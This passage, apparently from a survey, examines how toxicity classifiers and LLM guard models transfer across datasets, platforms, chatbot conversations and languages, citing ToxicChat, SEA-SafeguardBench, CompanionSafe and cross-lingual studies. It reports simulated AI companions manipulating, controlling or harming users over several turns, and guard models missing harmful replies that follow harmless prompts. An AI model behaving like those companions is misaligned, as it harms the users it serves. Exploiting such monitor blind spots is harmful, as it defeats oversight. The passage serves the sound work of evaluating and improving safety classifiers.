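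Wiegand and colleagues tested transfer between platforms. On the boosted random sample of tweets, FastText scored 87.3 when trained on tweets from that sample, 85.8 when trained on the boosted random sample of Wikipedia comments, and 60.9 when trained on the Waseem dataset, which also comes from Twitter. Changing how the tweets were collected lowered the score by about 26 points, compared with 1.5 points for changing the platform.

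In both boosted samples, about 76% of the abusive posts contain a word from a list of abusive words, compared with only 44% in the Waseem dataset. The rest of the abuse in the Waseem dataset is implicit, such as the tweet "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman". Swearing is probably similar enough on Wikipedia and Twitter for a word-based classifier to recognise it on both. The 1.5-point loss therefore suggests mainly that the detection of open insults transfers well between the two platforms.

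Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that Wiegand and colleagues had compared sampling methods across different sources of text. They drew a boosted random sample and a topic sample from the same source and trained a classifier on each. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with boosted random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. On news-site comments from the Civil Comments platform, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9, respectively. F1 was lower with topic sampling on both sources, but it differed more between the sources than between the sampling methods.

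This weakens the case that sampling explains everything. But Wikipedia and Civil Comments also used different labelling procedures, so the effect of the "source" includes the effect of the labels. Razo and Kübler also tested each classifier on the kind of sample it was trained on, so their results show how difficult each sample is, not how well a classifier transfers from it.

Researchers also disagree about which datasets produce the most transferable classifiers. Swamy and colleagues favour datasets with a large share of abusive posts. Wiegand and colleagues got their best results from the two datasets with the smallest shares, which they attribute to explicit abuse and less biased sampling. Yin and Zubiaga found no consistent answer in the studies up to 2021.

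A classifier can also transfer poorly between datasets on the same subject. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) assembled 13 datasets and kept only their English tweets. A BERT-type model trained on a sexism dataset called *Call me sexist, but* had a macro-F1 of 87 on held-out tweets from that dataset, but 52 on a second dataset that also consists largely of sexist and harmless tweets. A model trained on all the datasets together scored 85.5 on the second dataset, so the second test was not much harder. The transfer therefore lowered the score by about 33 points, even though the platform, the language and most of the subject matter were unchanged.

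In other cases, a more difficult test explains most of the drop. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual BERT model on one English dataset, OLID, and tested it on the English part of another, MLMA. Macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431, which they attribute mainly to different annotation standards. But even their best model trained with MLMA data scored only 0.538 on the same test. If we use 0.538 as the in-domain baseline, the transfer accounts for 11 of the 36 points lost and the harder test for the other 25. About 88% of the English MLMA posts are labelled offensive, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.47, more than the transferred model did.

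The table collects pairs from these studies, with all scores out of 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Platform | Baseline | Transferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, boosted random sample (Wiegand and colleagues) | Tweets, boosted random sample | Changes | 87.3 | 85.8 | 1.5 |
| Waseem tweets (Wiegand and colleagues) | The same boosted random sample | Same | 87.3 | 60.9 | 26.4 |
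| Remaining Waseem tweets (Swamy and colleagues) | Hateful and offensive tweets | Same | 93.5 | 53.0 | 40.5 |
| Sexism dataset (Antypas and Camacho-Collados) | Second, mostly sexism dataset | Same | 85.5* | 52 | 33.5 |
| OLID (Ren and colleagues) | English part of MLMA | Same | 53.8* | 43.1 | 10.7 |

\* Score of a model trained on the target data together with other datasets.

### Changing only the topic

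All these pairs differ in several ways. For *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz designed their data so that only the topic would vary within each language. They collected 100,000 tweets each in English and Turkish, with 20,000 per language on each of five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. The same group of 20 annotators labelled all the tweets as hateful, offensive or normal, using the same guidelines. The English tweets came from more than 85,000 users, so no small group of authors could dominate them.

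The team trained a model on each topic, tested it on the other four, and divided its score by that of a model trained on the tested topic. The resulting "recovery ratio" averaged 96% in English and 92% in Turkish, or losses of about 3 and 6 points. Tweets about gender were among the hardest for models trained on other topics to classify, with a recovery ratio of 91% in both languages. Models trained on sports lost the most when tested on other topics, possibly because sports fans have their own slang.

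Football tweets caused many false alarms in the Waseem dataset, but a new topic did little damage here because Toraman and colleagues used the same keywords to collect the harmful and the harmless tweets on each topic. In the English sports data, 12,942 of 20,000 tweets are normal, so "football" is a weak clue to the label and the model has to learn something else. A narrow topic therefore becomes a problem when the collection method ties it to one of the labels.

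The 96% looks better than it is because of the metric. Toraman and colleagues used weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, and only 7% of the English tweets are hateful. If F1 on the hateful class fell by 40 points and nothing else changed, weighted F1 would fall by only 3 points, which is the entire average loss in English. A model that labelled every tweet as normal would still recover 63%. Hateful tweets make up 28% of the Turkish data, so weighted F1 would show such a failure more clearly there, and recovery was indeed lower.

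The study also includes a BERT model that another team had trained on posts from Twitter and Gab, a small social network. Its weighted F1 on the English tweets was 0.77, which is 94% of the 0.82 scored by a BERT model trained on those tweets. Even a complete change of dataset can therefore appear as only a small drop in weighted F1, so the 96% is not directly comparable with the drops of 30 or 40 points in macro-F1.

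Together, the experiments narrow down the causes of the largest drops in performance. The platform can't be the main cause, because those drops occurred between sets of tweets, while performance barely fell between Wikipedia and Twitter. A change of topic can't fully explain them either, since a classifier lost 33 points between two datasets that are largely about sexism. The remaining possible causes are shortcuts that classifiers learn from the way posts were collected, differences in the share and type of abuse in each dataset, and disagreement about what counts as hateful. To separate these, researchers would have to collect posts in two ways and have one group of annotators label both sets, or have two groups label the same posts under different rules.

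### Repairing the data

The most direct fix is to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the suspicious words, such as "football". Most of these tweets would be harmless, so the words would lose their association with abuse. They also recommend limiting the number of posts per author. Dixon and colleagues similarly added harmless comments containing identity words. Another team left the data unchanged and penalised the classifier during training for giving weight to identity words. Yin and Zubiaga report that the classifier then relied more on aggressive words such as "destroys" and "poisoned".

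These repairs only work for shortcuts that somebody has noticed. A more general option is to train on many datasets at once, so that the others dilute the peculiarities of any one. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet, a BERT-type model, on all their datasets together, and its macro-F1 averaged 70.1 over 12 test sets, compared with 58.3 for the best model trained on a single dataset. Training on a mixed and balanced sample no larger than that single dataset still gave an average of 68.6, so most of the gain did not come from having more data.

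However, the pool contained training examples from all 12 datasets, so none of the tests was really new to the model. The team also built a new test from tweets about women's rights and homophobia, on which the pooled model scored 61.0 and the best single-dataset model 58.6. The model trained on the smaller balanced sample scored highest, at 69.2. Only 20 of the 171 tweets in this test were hateful, so classifying a few tweets differently could change the ranking.

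An operator who has some labelled posts from the target platform can continue training the classifier on them. Ren and colleagues tried this with 500 English MLMA posts, which raised macro-F1 on the target from 0.431 to 0.510. But the model's average score on OLID, its original training source, fell from 0.795 to 0.435 over three runs. The three runs ended at 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248, so an operator could not have predicted the drop from a single run. Models trained on a mixture of old and new data lost 3 to 4 points on OLID. A company that moderates several platforms with one classifier should therefore keep its old training data and mix some of it with the new posts.

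### Training for platforms the classifier hasn't seen

Domain generalisation tries to prepare a classifier for a new platform without any examples from it. The developer trains on several platforms and rewards the classifier for learning what they have in common. SCL-Fish, a method from 2022, does this in two ways. The "Fish" part compares gradients, the directions in which each platform's data would change the model's weights. For two platforms with average error L and gradients g₁ and g₂, the training objective is roughly

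L − γ (g₁ · g₂)

where the constant γ sets the strength of the reward. The product g₁ · g₂ is large when a change that reduces the error on one platform also reduces it on the other. Learning that "football" signals abuse would help on the first platform and hurt on the second, so the two gradients would conflict and the method would discourage it. The "SCL" part, supervised contrastive learning, pulls the internal representations of posts with the same label together, whichever platform they come from, and pushes those with different labels apart.

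Such a method can remove only the shortcuts that differ between the training platforms. If every team searched for identity words, "Muslim" will be associated with abuse in all the datasets, the gradients will be similar, and the classifier will learn the association. The method also can't resolve conflicting labels. If two teams label rough jokes between friends differently, the contrastive part will push apart posts that are nearly identical.

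Causal and disentangling methods rely on stronger assumptions about what stays the same across platforms. A disentangling method splits a post's representation into a part that varies with the platform, such as which group is attacked, and a part that doesn't. It then classifies the post using the second part. PEACE, a causal method from 2023, guides the classifier with estimates of a post's sentiment and aggression, on the assumption that both contribute to hatefulness on every platform.

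That theory fits open abuse better than implicit abuse. The tweet about intelligent conversations with women isn't aggressive in tone, so a classifier that relied on aggression could easily miss it. Removing information about the target group may also bring limited gains, because changing the target group lowers scores by only a few points if the results of Toraman and colleagues hold up under a stricter metric. And a developer can't establish from labelled posts alone that aggression is a causal feature, or that it will have the same relation to hate on the next platform.

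### Have larger models closed the gap?

Large language models are pretrained on text from many platforms before they are trained to moderate, so they should depend less on the quirks of one labelled dataset. To test this, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets containing about 650,000 examples from Twitter, Reddit, Gab, Wikipedia and elsewhere. They turned each label into a question and answer, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on the result.

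To measure transfer, the researchers repeated the training nine times, each time leaving out the training examples from one test dataset. The average score over 17 tasks was 50.4 for the original model without fine-tuning, 56.4 for models trained only on the other datasets, and 70.3 for the model trained on everything. Training on about 35 other datasets added 6 points, and including examples from the target dataset added about 14 more.

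The problem is smaller than those 14 points suggest for an operator who only wants to know whether a post is harmful. Many of the 17 tasks require something more specific, such as identifying the type of sexism or the exact toxic words, which few or no other datasets cover. Five only require deciding whether a text is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous. The averages on these five are 67.4, 73.2 and 78.2, so the gap is 5 points. GPT-5 mini, a general OpenAI model given only a prompt, averages 74.6 on the same five.

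A language model that has never trained on the target dataset now comes within about 5 points of one that has. This is a large improvement on the losses of 20 to 40 points in the earlier studies, although the datasets differ. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The fine-tuned model had trained on other datasets from the same platforms, so the test measured transfer to new datasets more than to new platforms. The test data has also been public for years, so GPT-5 mini may have seen some of it. On the other hand, GPT-5 mini is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

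The average also hides some failures. One task is to decide whether a hateful tweet is aimed at an individual or at a group in general. The original model scored 33.3, training on the other datasets lowered this to 29.3, and adding examples from the task's own dataset raised it to 80.0. Edman and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in guidelines or collection methods. About half of the examples in that dataset count as targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the two datasets with a similar task. A bigger model may not help, because the post alone doesn't show which team's rules apply. Fine-tuning a model eight times as large raised the overall average only from 70.3 to 71.7, but the researchers did not repeat the test with left-out datasets at that size.

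Few studies so far compare platforms directly. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (2025), a review of the field, notes that many studies concentrate on a single platform or language. One exception is *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), which tests four models on memes from 4chan, X and the Chinese platform Weibo. Qwen3-VL, an open model with eight billion parameters, had the highest accuracy and F1 on all three platforms. Google's Gemini 3 was usually right when it flagged something on X or Weibo, but it missed much of the hate there. As a group, the four models performed considerably better on some platforms than on others, and giving them the text of the post along with the meme improved results on every platform.

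## From posts to conversations with a chatbot

The datasets in the previous section consist of posts that people wrote for other people, and annotators mostly judged each post alone. Conversations with a chatbot differ in both respects. Users mostly ask questions and give instructions, so a harmful message may contain no insult, slur or threat. The chatbot also writes much of the text, and its replies can do harm even when the request was innocent.

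An exchange with a chatbot can be harmful even when neither message is harmful on its own. If a user asks whether to tell a doctor about the side effects of a new medicine, "Yes, you should" is sound advice. The same reply could be fatal if the user had asked whether to stop taking heart medication after a few good days. Sometimes the harm depends on a longer sequence. A user might mention in her first message that she is 14, say in the third that she has been skipping meals, and ask in the fifth how to ignore hunger. An adult on an ordinary diet might ask the same question, but giving this user tips would help a child starve herself.

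A short formula shows what a classifier loses if it reads only the reply. Write r for the reply, c for the conversation before it and y for the label. Then

P(y | r) = Σ_c P(c | r) P(y | r, c)

The right side averages the label over all the conversations that could have led to the reply. Suppose that "Yes, you should" answers a dangerous question 1% of the time in one service and 10% of the time in another. The reply is then ten times as likely to be harmful in the second service, even though annotators in both would agree about every complete exchange. This difference appears as concept shift for a classifier that reads only replies, but it is only covariate shift for one that also reads the conversation.

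### ToxicChat: what people typed into a real chatbot

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a toxicity dataset built from a sample of the opening messages that people sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The researchers treated a prompt as harmless if Perspective API scored it below about 0.04, which saved them from labelling 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts. Four of them labelled the rest and a further 2,756 prompts, with two people labelling each prompt, and the team discussed every disagreement. The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, of which 7.1% are toxic.

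OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API missed most of the toxic prompts. OpenAI's service had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%. Perspective, at its recommended threshold of 0.7, had a recall of 2.7%. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because the team scored the tools only on prompts that people had labelled, which left out any toxic prompts that Perspective had rated as almost certainly harmless. HateBERT, a model built on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged too many prompts. It caught 77.3% of the toxic ones, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Its F1 was 11.6, whereas flagging every prompt would score about 13, given that 7.1% of the prompts are toxic.

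To find out how much the training data mattered, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The scores are averages over five runs. F1 is for the toxic class only, so the losses aren't directly comparable with the macro-F1 losses in the previous section.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
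| Hate-speech tweets | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen (statements generated by GPT-3) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from web pages) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Six other datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

The model trained on Jigsaw comments scored about 44 points below the in-domain baseline of 72.1. More than half of the prompts it flagged were toxic, but it missed four in five toxic prompts. One would expect this pattern from a classifier that recognises open abuse but overlooks politely worded requests for toxic content.

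The best result from another dataset came from *ConvAbuse*, for which Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) collected abuse that people had typed at three conversational systems. They found more sexual aggression towards the systems' personas than in other abuse datasets. The result is weak evidence that conversational training data transfers better, because the five ConvAbuse runs had a standard deviation of 8 points and sentences from ordinary web pages did almost as well. Combining all six outside datasets, one of which consisted of film reviews, gave a lower score than ConvAbuse alone.

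The 44-point gap also reflects differences in labelling. The same four people labelled the ToxicChat model's training and test data, and they counted as toxic sexual requests that the annotators of Wikipedia comments rarely had to judge. As with the pairs of tweet datasets, the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar texts from that of different labelling rules.

Lin and colleagues also gave the classifier Vicuna's reply. F1 was 72.1 with the user's message alone, 63.3 with the reply alone and 72.6 with both, which was not a significant improvement over the message alone. The labels describe the user's message, so the reply could serve only as a clue to what the user had asked, and the result doesn't show that replies can go unchecked.

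ToxicChat has been a standard test ever since, but it covers a narrow range of chatbot use. It contains only opening messages, more than 99% of them in English, from people trying out a research demo in spring 2023.

### Current guard models on the same test

Guard models were designed for prompts like these, yet their F1 scores on ToxicChat vary widely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives 53.8 for Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 51.3 for Llama Guard 4, 70.8 for WildGuard and 75.6 for Nvidia's NemoGuard. Qwen3Guard scores 68.9 if its middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe, and 82.8 if it counts as safe.

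Counting controversial prompts as safe raises the score on ToxicChat by 14 points. On Aegis, another set of prompts, it lowers the score from 91.4 to 76.0. The Qwen team attributes this difference to ToxicChat's more permissive labels. Much of the apparent poor transfer to ToxicChat is therefore disagreement about borderline prompts. With the better setting, a general guard model beats the RoBERTa model that Lin and colleagues trained on ToxicChat, though RoBERTa is far smaller and a modern model trained on the same data would probably score higher. An operator needs some labelled prompts from the target platform to know which setting is better.

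The scores also depend on who runs the evaluation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen guard models, reports F1 scores on ToxicChat of 30 for Llama Guard 3 and 26 for Llama Guard 4, about 25 points below the Qwen team's figures for the same models. The two teams may have used different instructions, thresholds or portions of the dataset. Because scores for the same model can differ this much, a difference of a few points between guard models from separate reports means little.

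Some models have also been trained on ToxicChat. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), the best model on a later version of the dataset is ToxicChat-T5-Large, which was trained on ToxicChat's training examples, so its score measures in-domain performance. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that one guard model's training data overlaps with at least 3.2% of the test set. Qwen3Guard's training data may also include ToxicChat, but its score rises by 14 points when evaluators change how they count its borderline verdicts, which would be unlikely if it had memorised ToxicChat's labels.

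*CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of cases where a model's verdict differed from ToxicChat's label. Many of these disagreements arose because the verdict and the label applied to different things. When a user asks for something harmful and the chatbot refuses, the prompt is toxic but the exchange as a whole does no damage. Other disagreements concerned borderline sexual content and harassment.

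Such cases arise because some dataset builders let a risky prompt pass, expecting the chatbot to answer it safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the chatbot. The Qwen team suspects that this is why the labels from guard models and benchmarks differ more for prompts than for replies. Moving a guard model between services that treat risky prompts differently is therefore another case of concept shift.

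### How often does the previous message matter?

Before ToxicChat, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had studied conversations in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger, and mixed them with harmless chat. A BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 83 on Wikipedia comments but 68 on this chat. A model also trained on the crowdworkers' messages scored 88 on the chat. About 10% of the texts were offensive in both tests, so a change in prevalence can't explain the first model's lower score on chat.

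The team then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with something offensive that the existing classifiers would rate as safe. The motivating example was "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as a reply to someone who asks about hurting themselves. A BERT model given the conversation, with the start of the last message marked, had an F1 of 66.4 on these replies, compared with 59.0 for a model given only the last message. Adding the conversation lowered the F1 of FastText, which averages its input words, from 37.1 to 23.6. Without the marker, the conversation helped BERT only about half as much. The benefit of context therefore depends on how well a model can use it.

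These workers were looking for replies that would fool a classifier, so the experiment can't show how common such replies are. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) instead took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of annotators saw each comment alone, and another also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. The team also trained a range of classifiers with another 20,000 comments and found no evidence that context improved them.

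Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments from news sites, and 94.7% kept the same label. Among comments whose toxicity score changed, context usually made them seem less toxic, whereas on Wikipedia it had more often made them seem more toxic. Some of the changes may not be due to context, because different people rated the comments with and without it. Giving Perspective API the previous comment reduced its error only on comments for which context clearly mattered, and these were too rare to lower the average error over all comments.

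A 5% rate of changed labels can understate how much context matters for detecting abuse, because most comments are harmless with or without it. In the Wikipedia sample, annotators who saw the context called 16 comments toxic, and 9 of these had seemed harmless to the group without it. So more than half were recognisable as toxic only in context. Sixteen comments are too few for a reliable estimate, but this share matters more than the 5% to a moderator who wants to catch abuse.

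Context is also likely to matter more in a chatbot's replies than in forum comments. A reply to a request can do harm simply by agreeing. People may act on a chatbot's advice, so its safety depends on what they have said about their health, age or state of mind. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) built the DiaSafety dataset around such cases. It contains about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply, mostly from Reddit, with others from existing datasets and chatbots. Annotators had checked that each reply was harmless on its own. In 5,181 pairs, the reply is unsafe in context, for example because it encourages suicide, agrees with a racist remark or gives medical advice without qualification.

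Perspective API did badly on these pairs of messages and replies. Its macro-F1 was 40.8 with only the reply and 58.3 with both messages, compared with 50.8 for random guessing. RoBERTa classifiers trained on DiaSafety, which also had to classify the type of harm, had an overall F1 of 84.0 with context and 70.6 without. The score without context is surprisingly high, since the replies are supposed to be harmless on their own. Much of it probably comes from shortcuts. For instance, the classifier for medical advice scored 90.9 without context, because medical words and suggestions are easy to detect in the reply.

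Sun and colleagues also found that earlier training on toxic comments may make a classifier harder to adapt to conversations. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, reached a macro-F1 of 79.9 after further training on DiaSafety, while RoBERTa models without the earlier training reached 85.7. However, the two scores are not directly comparable, because the higher one came from five specialised classifiers working together.

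DiaSafety shows that classifiers fail when the label depends on context, but its builders selected such cases, so it can't show how common they are. Modern chatbots also tend to write long answers that repeat the question, which makes many harmful replies recognisable on their own. Measuring how often context matters would require an experiment like the one on Wikipedia comments, with a random sample of chatbot conversations and two groups of annotators.

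### Checking the reply

A guard model that checks replies usually reads the prompt too, which can mislead it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, sorts pairs of prompts and replies into four groups according to whether each part is harmful. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 87% of the pairs in which both parts were harmless, but it misclassified over 99% of those in which a harmless prompt had a harmful reply, often by calling both parts harmless.

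The benchmark's scoring rules make this result look somewhat worse than it is. Annotators could label a text "sensitive" if it was neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive replies as harmful, so they placed a sensitive prompt with a sensitive reply in the group with the 99% failure rate. They also counted a pair as misclassified if the model got either part wrong. Still, a guard model that gets almost none of these pairs right offers little protection when a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

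To test how the prompt influenced the verdict, the team hid it while Llama Guard 3 judged the reply. When both the prompt and the reply were harmful, the share of pairs in which the model flagged only the prompt rose from 16% to 26%. When only the prompt was harmful, the share in which it wrongly flagged both fell from 4% to 1%. Hiding a harmless prompt made little difference. The model was apparently using a harmful prompt as a sign that the reply was harmful too. This works well on data in which harmful replies nearly always follow harmful prompts, but fails when a harmful reply follows a harmless prompt.

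Guard models generally seem to do worse on replies than on prompts. WildGuardTest contains both, and in the Qwen team's results every guard model scores lower on the replies. The gap ranges from about 2 points for the larger ShieldGemma model to 13.5 points for WildGuard. Some of the gap may arise because the share of harmful texts differs between the two halves of the test.

Reasoning models add another kind of text, the notes they write before they answer. These notes are long, informal and loosely organised, unlike the finished replies that most guard models were trained on. On a test of such notes and the answers that followed, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 59.3, while Qwen3Guard, which was trained on reasoning text, had 84.0.

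### Harm that appears later in the conversation

A test of opening messages, such as ToxicChat, also misses conversations that start well and go wrong later. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes real examples from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In these conversations of two to five turns (a turn is one user message and its reply), ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke one of the benchmark's requirements.

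Guard models can read a whole conversation, but developers often train and test them on synthetic ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports nearly perfect AUROC scores for existing guards on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, a small version of Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695, where 0.5 is chance, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. CRA-Net, a new model trained only on synthetic conversations, scored 0.919. Guards can therefore transfer from synthetic to human conversations, but a high score on synthetic ones doesn't guarantee it. Conversations also give classifiers new shortcuts, such as length. CRA-Net's developers left one dataset out of their main comparison because the length of its conversations was a confounding factor.

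*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of harm over several turns. It covers AI companions, which are chatbots on services such as Replika and Character.AI that play a friend or romantic partner. Its 13 categories of harm include familiar ones, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, as well as harms that exist only within a relationship, such as manipulating or controlling users, disregarding their feelings or being unfaithful to them.

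The team created 1,300 settings, each with an invented user, a matching companion and a situation that could provoke a particular harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. Each of ten models, including another copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, played the companion without being told what the test was about. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the companion had behaved harmfully. On a sample of 390 conversations, its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators at a kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

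On average, 9.8% of the one-turn conversations contained a harmful reply, compared with 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. Longer conversations have more replies that could be harmful, so this increase doesn't prove that companions become less safe as a conversation goes on. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being harmful, 51% of the seven-turn conversations would contain a harmful reply. In practice, the risk is concentrated in certain models and situations. At seven turns, the rate was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

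The rates don't describe conversations with ordinary users either. The team told the simulated user to keep pressing when the companion deflected, and chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for this role because it provoked the most failures. On a smaller sample, harmful behaviour occurred in 18.7% of conversations when Gemini played the user, compared with 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did.

### Training a guard model turn by turn

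Liao and colleagues turned the failures into training data for a guard model, CompanionGuard. Labelling a whole seven-turn conversation "unsafe" would be misleading if the first four replies were fine, because the model might learn to associate those replies, or the user's distress, with harm. The team therefore made two examples from each harmful conversation:

- The conversation up to the last reply before the first harmful one, labelled safe.
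- The same conversation up to and including the first harmful reply, labelled unsafe.

They discarded everything after that point. If the first reply was harmful, the conversation supplied only an unsafe example. They used 16,846 of the resulting 17,703 examples to fine-tune Llama Guard 3 and the other 857 to test it.

The method depends on finding the first harmful reply, which the team took to be the earliest one the judge quoted as evidence. But the judge may have quoted only the clearest offence and passed over a milder one before it. This may explain why the first reply was counted as harmful in only about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations (16.4% of the harmful ones), although 9.8% of one-turn conversations were harmful. If the judge did overlook early offences, some of the "safe" examples contain harmful replies.

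The table gives the results on the test examples. Macro-F1 is averaged over the 13 kinds of harm and the safe class, and all models received the same 13-category policy.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, harmful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.7 | 26.4 | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59.6 | 58.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| CompanionGuard | 73.5 | 77.5 | 68.3 |

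Even when given a written policy describing the new harms, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of zero on disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. After fine-tuning, its F1 rose to 78 on control and 76 on infidelity, but only to 46 on manipulation and 24 on disregard.

CompanionGuard's F1 of 77.5 on harmful examples is only slightly above the 76.2 that flagging everything would score, because 528 of the 857 test examples are harmful. The model improves on that rule mainly by naming the kind of harm more accurately and raising fewer false alarms. It still flags 27% of the safe examples and misses 26% of the harmful ones. At these rates, in a service where 5% of replies were harmful, only about one flag in eight would be correct.

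The labels may limit how well any guard model can score on this test. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned them with information about which harm each situation was meant to provoke. When it judged the test examples using only the general policy, as a deployed guard would, it matched its own labels 72% of the time.

Training turn by turn reduced false flags. The model trained this way wrongly flagged 27.1% of safe examples, compared with 45.9% for a model trained on the same number of examples cut from whole conversations. Both had a similar F1 on harmful examples. This is probably the study's most useful result for an operator, because the only change was where the training examples end.

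CompanionGuard's training conversations were all synthetic, so Liao and colleagues also tested it on two collections of real companion chats. On CompanionHarm, its F1 on harmful conversations was 42.0, compared with 27.5 for Llama Guard 3 with the same policy. On AICompanionBench, which consists of Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit, the scores were 59.3 and 30.4. Both gains are substantial, but a classifier that flagged every conversation would have scored 46 on the first collection and 88 on the second. The F1 on AICompanionBench implies that CompanionGuard caught between 42% and 54% of the harmful conversations there, compared with 74% of the harmful examples in its own synthetic test.

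## From one language to another

Most of the experiments so far used English texts, because English has far more labelled data than any other language. In May 2022, the largest public list of datasets for hate and abuse had 53 entries for English and 57 for 24 other languages combined (Röttger et al., 2022, *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*). A developer who needs a classifier for Bengali may therefore train one on English and use it on Bengali without any labelled Bengali examples, which is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (Jiang and Zubiaga, 2024) reviews 67 studies that transfer classifiers between languages, the earliest from 2018. Reported losses range from almost nothing to more than 50 points, and depend heavily on whether native speakers wrote the test texts or a machine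 translated them from English.

### Why transfer works at all, and where it breaks

Zero-shot transfer relies on a multilingual language model such as XLM-R, which was trained on unlabelled web text in 100 languages. The model uses the same weights for every language, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar internal representations, whatever their language. "I hate immigrants" and "Odio a los inmigrantes" therefore get similar representations. A classifier fine-tuned on English learns which representations correspond to hateful text, and it gives Spanish sentences with similar representations the same label.

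In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used this property to build a guard model. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's representations of the prompts in each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by how close these averages were. Within the Indic group, a model trained only on Hindi translations of safety data had an average F1 of 86.1 on Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for a model trained on Sindhi translations.

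The shared representation space is less reliable for languages that contributed little text to pretraining, which also makes them poor languages to transfer from. Across 15 Indic languages, the model trained on Hindi averaged 85.6 and the one trained on Sindhi averaged 78.0, although poorer Sindhi translations may explain part of the gap.

Word splitting can also hurt performance in some languages. A multilingual model has a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, and it splits any other word into fragments. Icelandic words have many inflected forms, so the model splits many of them. Bansal and Mishra blame this for Icelandic having the lowest average of the 11 low-resource languages they tested with their larger model, 82.6 compared with 86.3 for English. They didn't report how finely the model splits each language, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Their table gives little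 support to their suggestion that languages in Latin script do more consistently well. The larger model averages 84.9 on the six low-resource languages in Latin script and 84.6 on the five in other scripts.

Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, as in "Tu total loser hai, get off my feed", which combines Hindi and English. Such code-mixed text is hard to classify partly because writers improvise the spelling. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) tested four guard models on harmful prompts that GPT-4 had blended from several languages. All four scored 5 to 43 points lower than on the English versions. But three did at least as well on the blends as on prompts entirely in other languages, and the fourth was 1.5 points worse. The difficulty seems to come more from the unfamiliar languages than from the mixing, at least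 for artificial blends like these.

### When a swear word looks like misogyny

A shared representation can also cause a classifier to make errors when two words have the same literal meaning but different uses. In *Exposing the Limits of Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Debora Nozza gives the example of the Spanish word "puta", which literally means "prostitute" but which Spanish speakers often use as an intensifier, with no reference to women. A classifier that has learned from English tweets to treat the equivalent word as misogynistic will flag harmless Spanish tweets.

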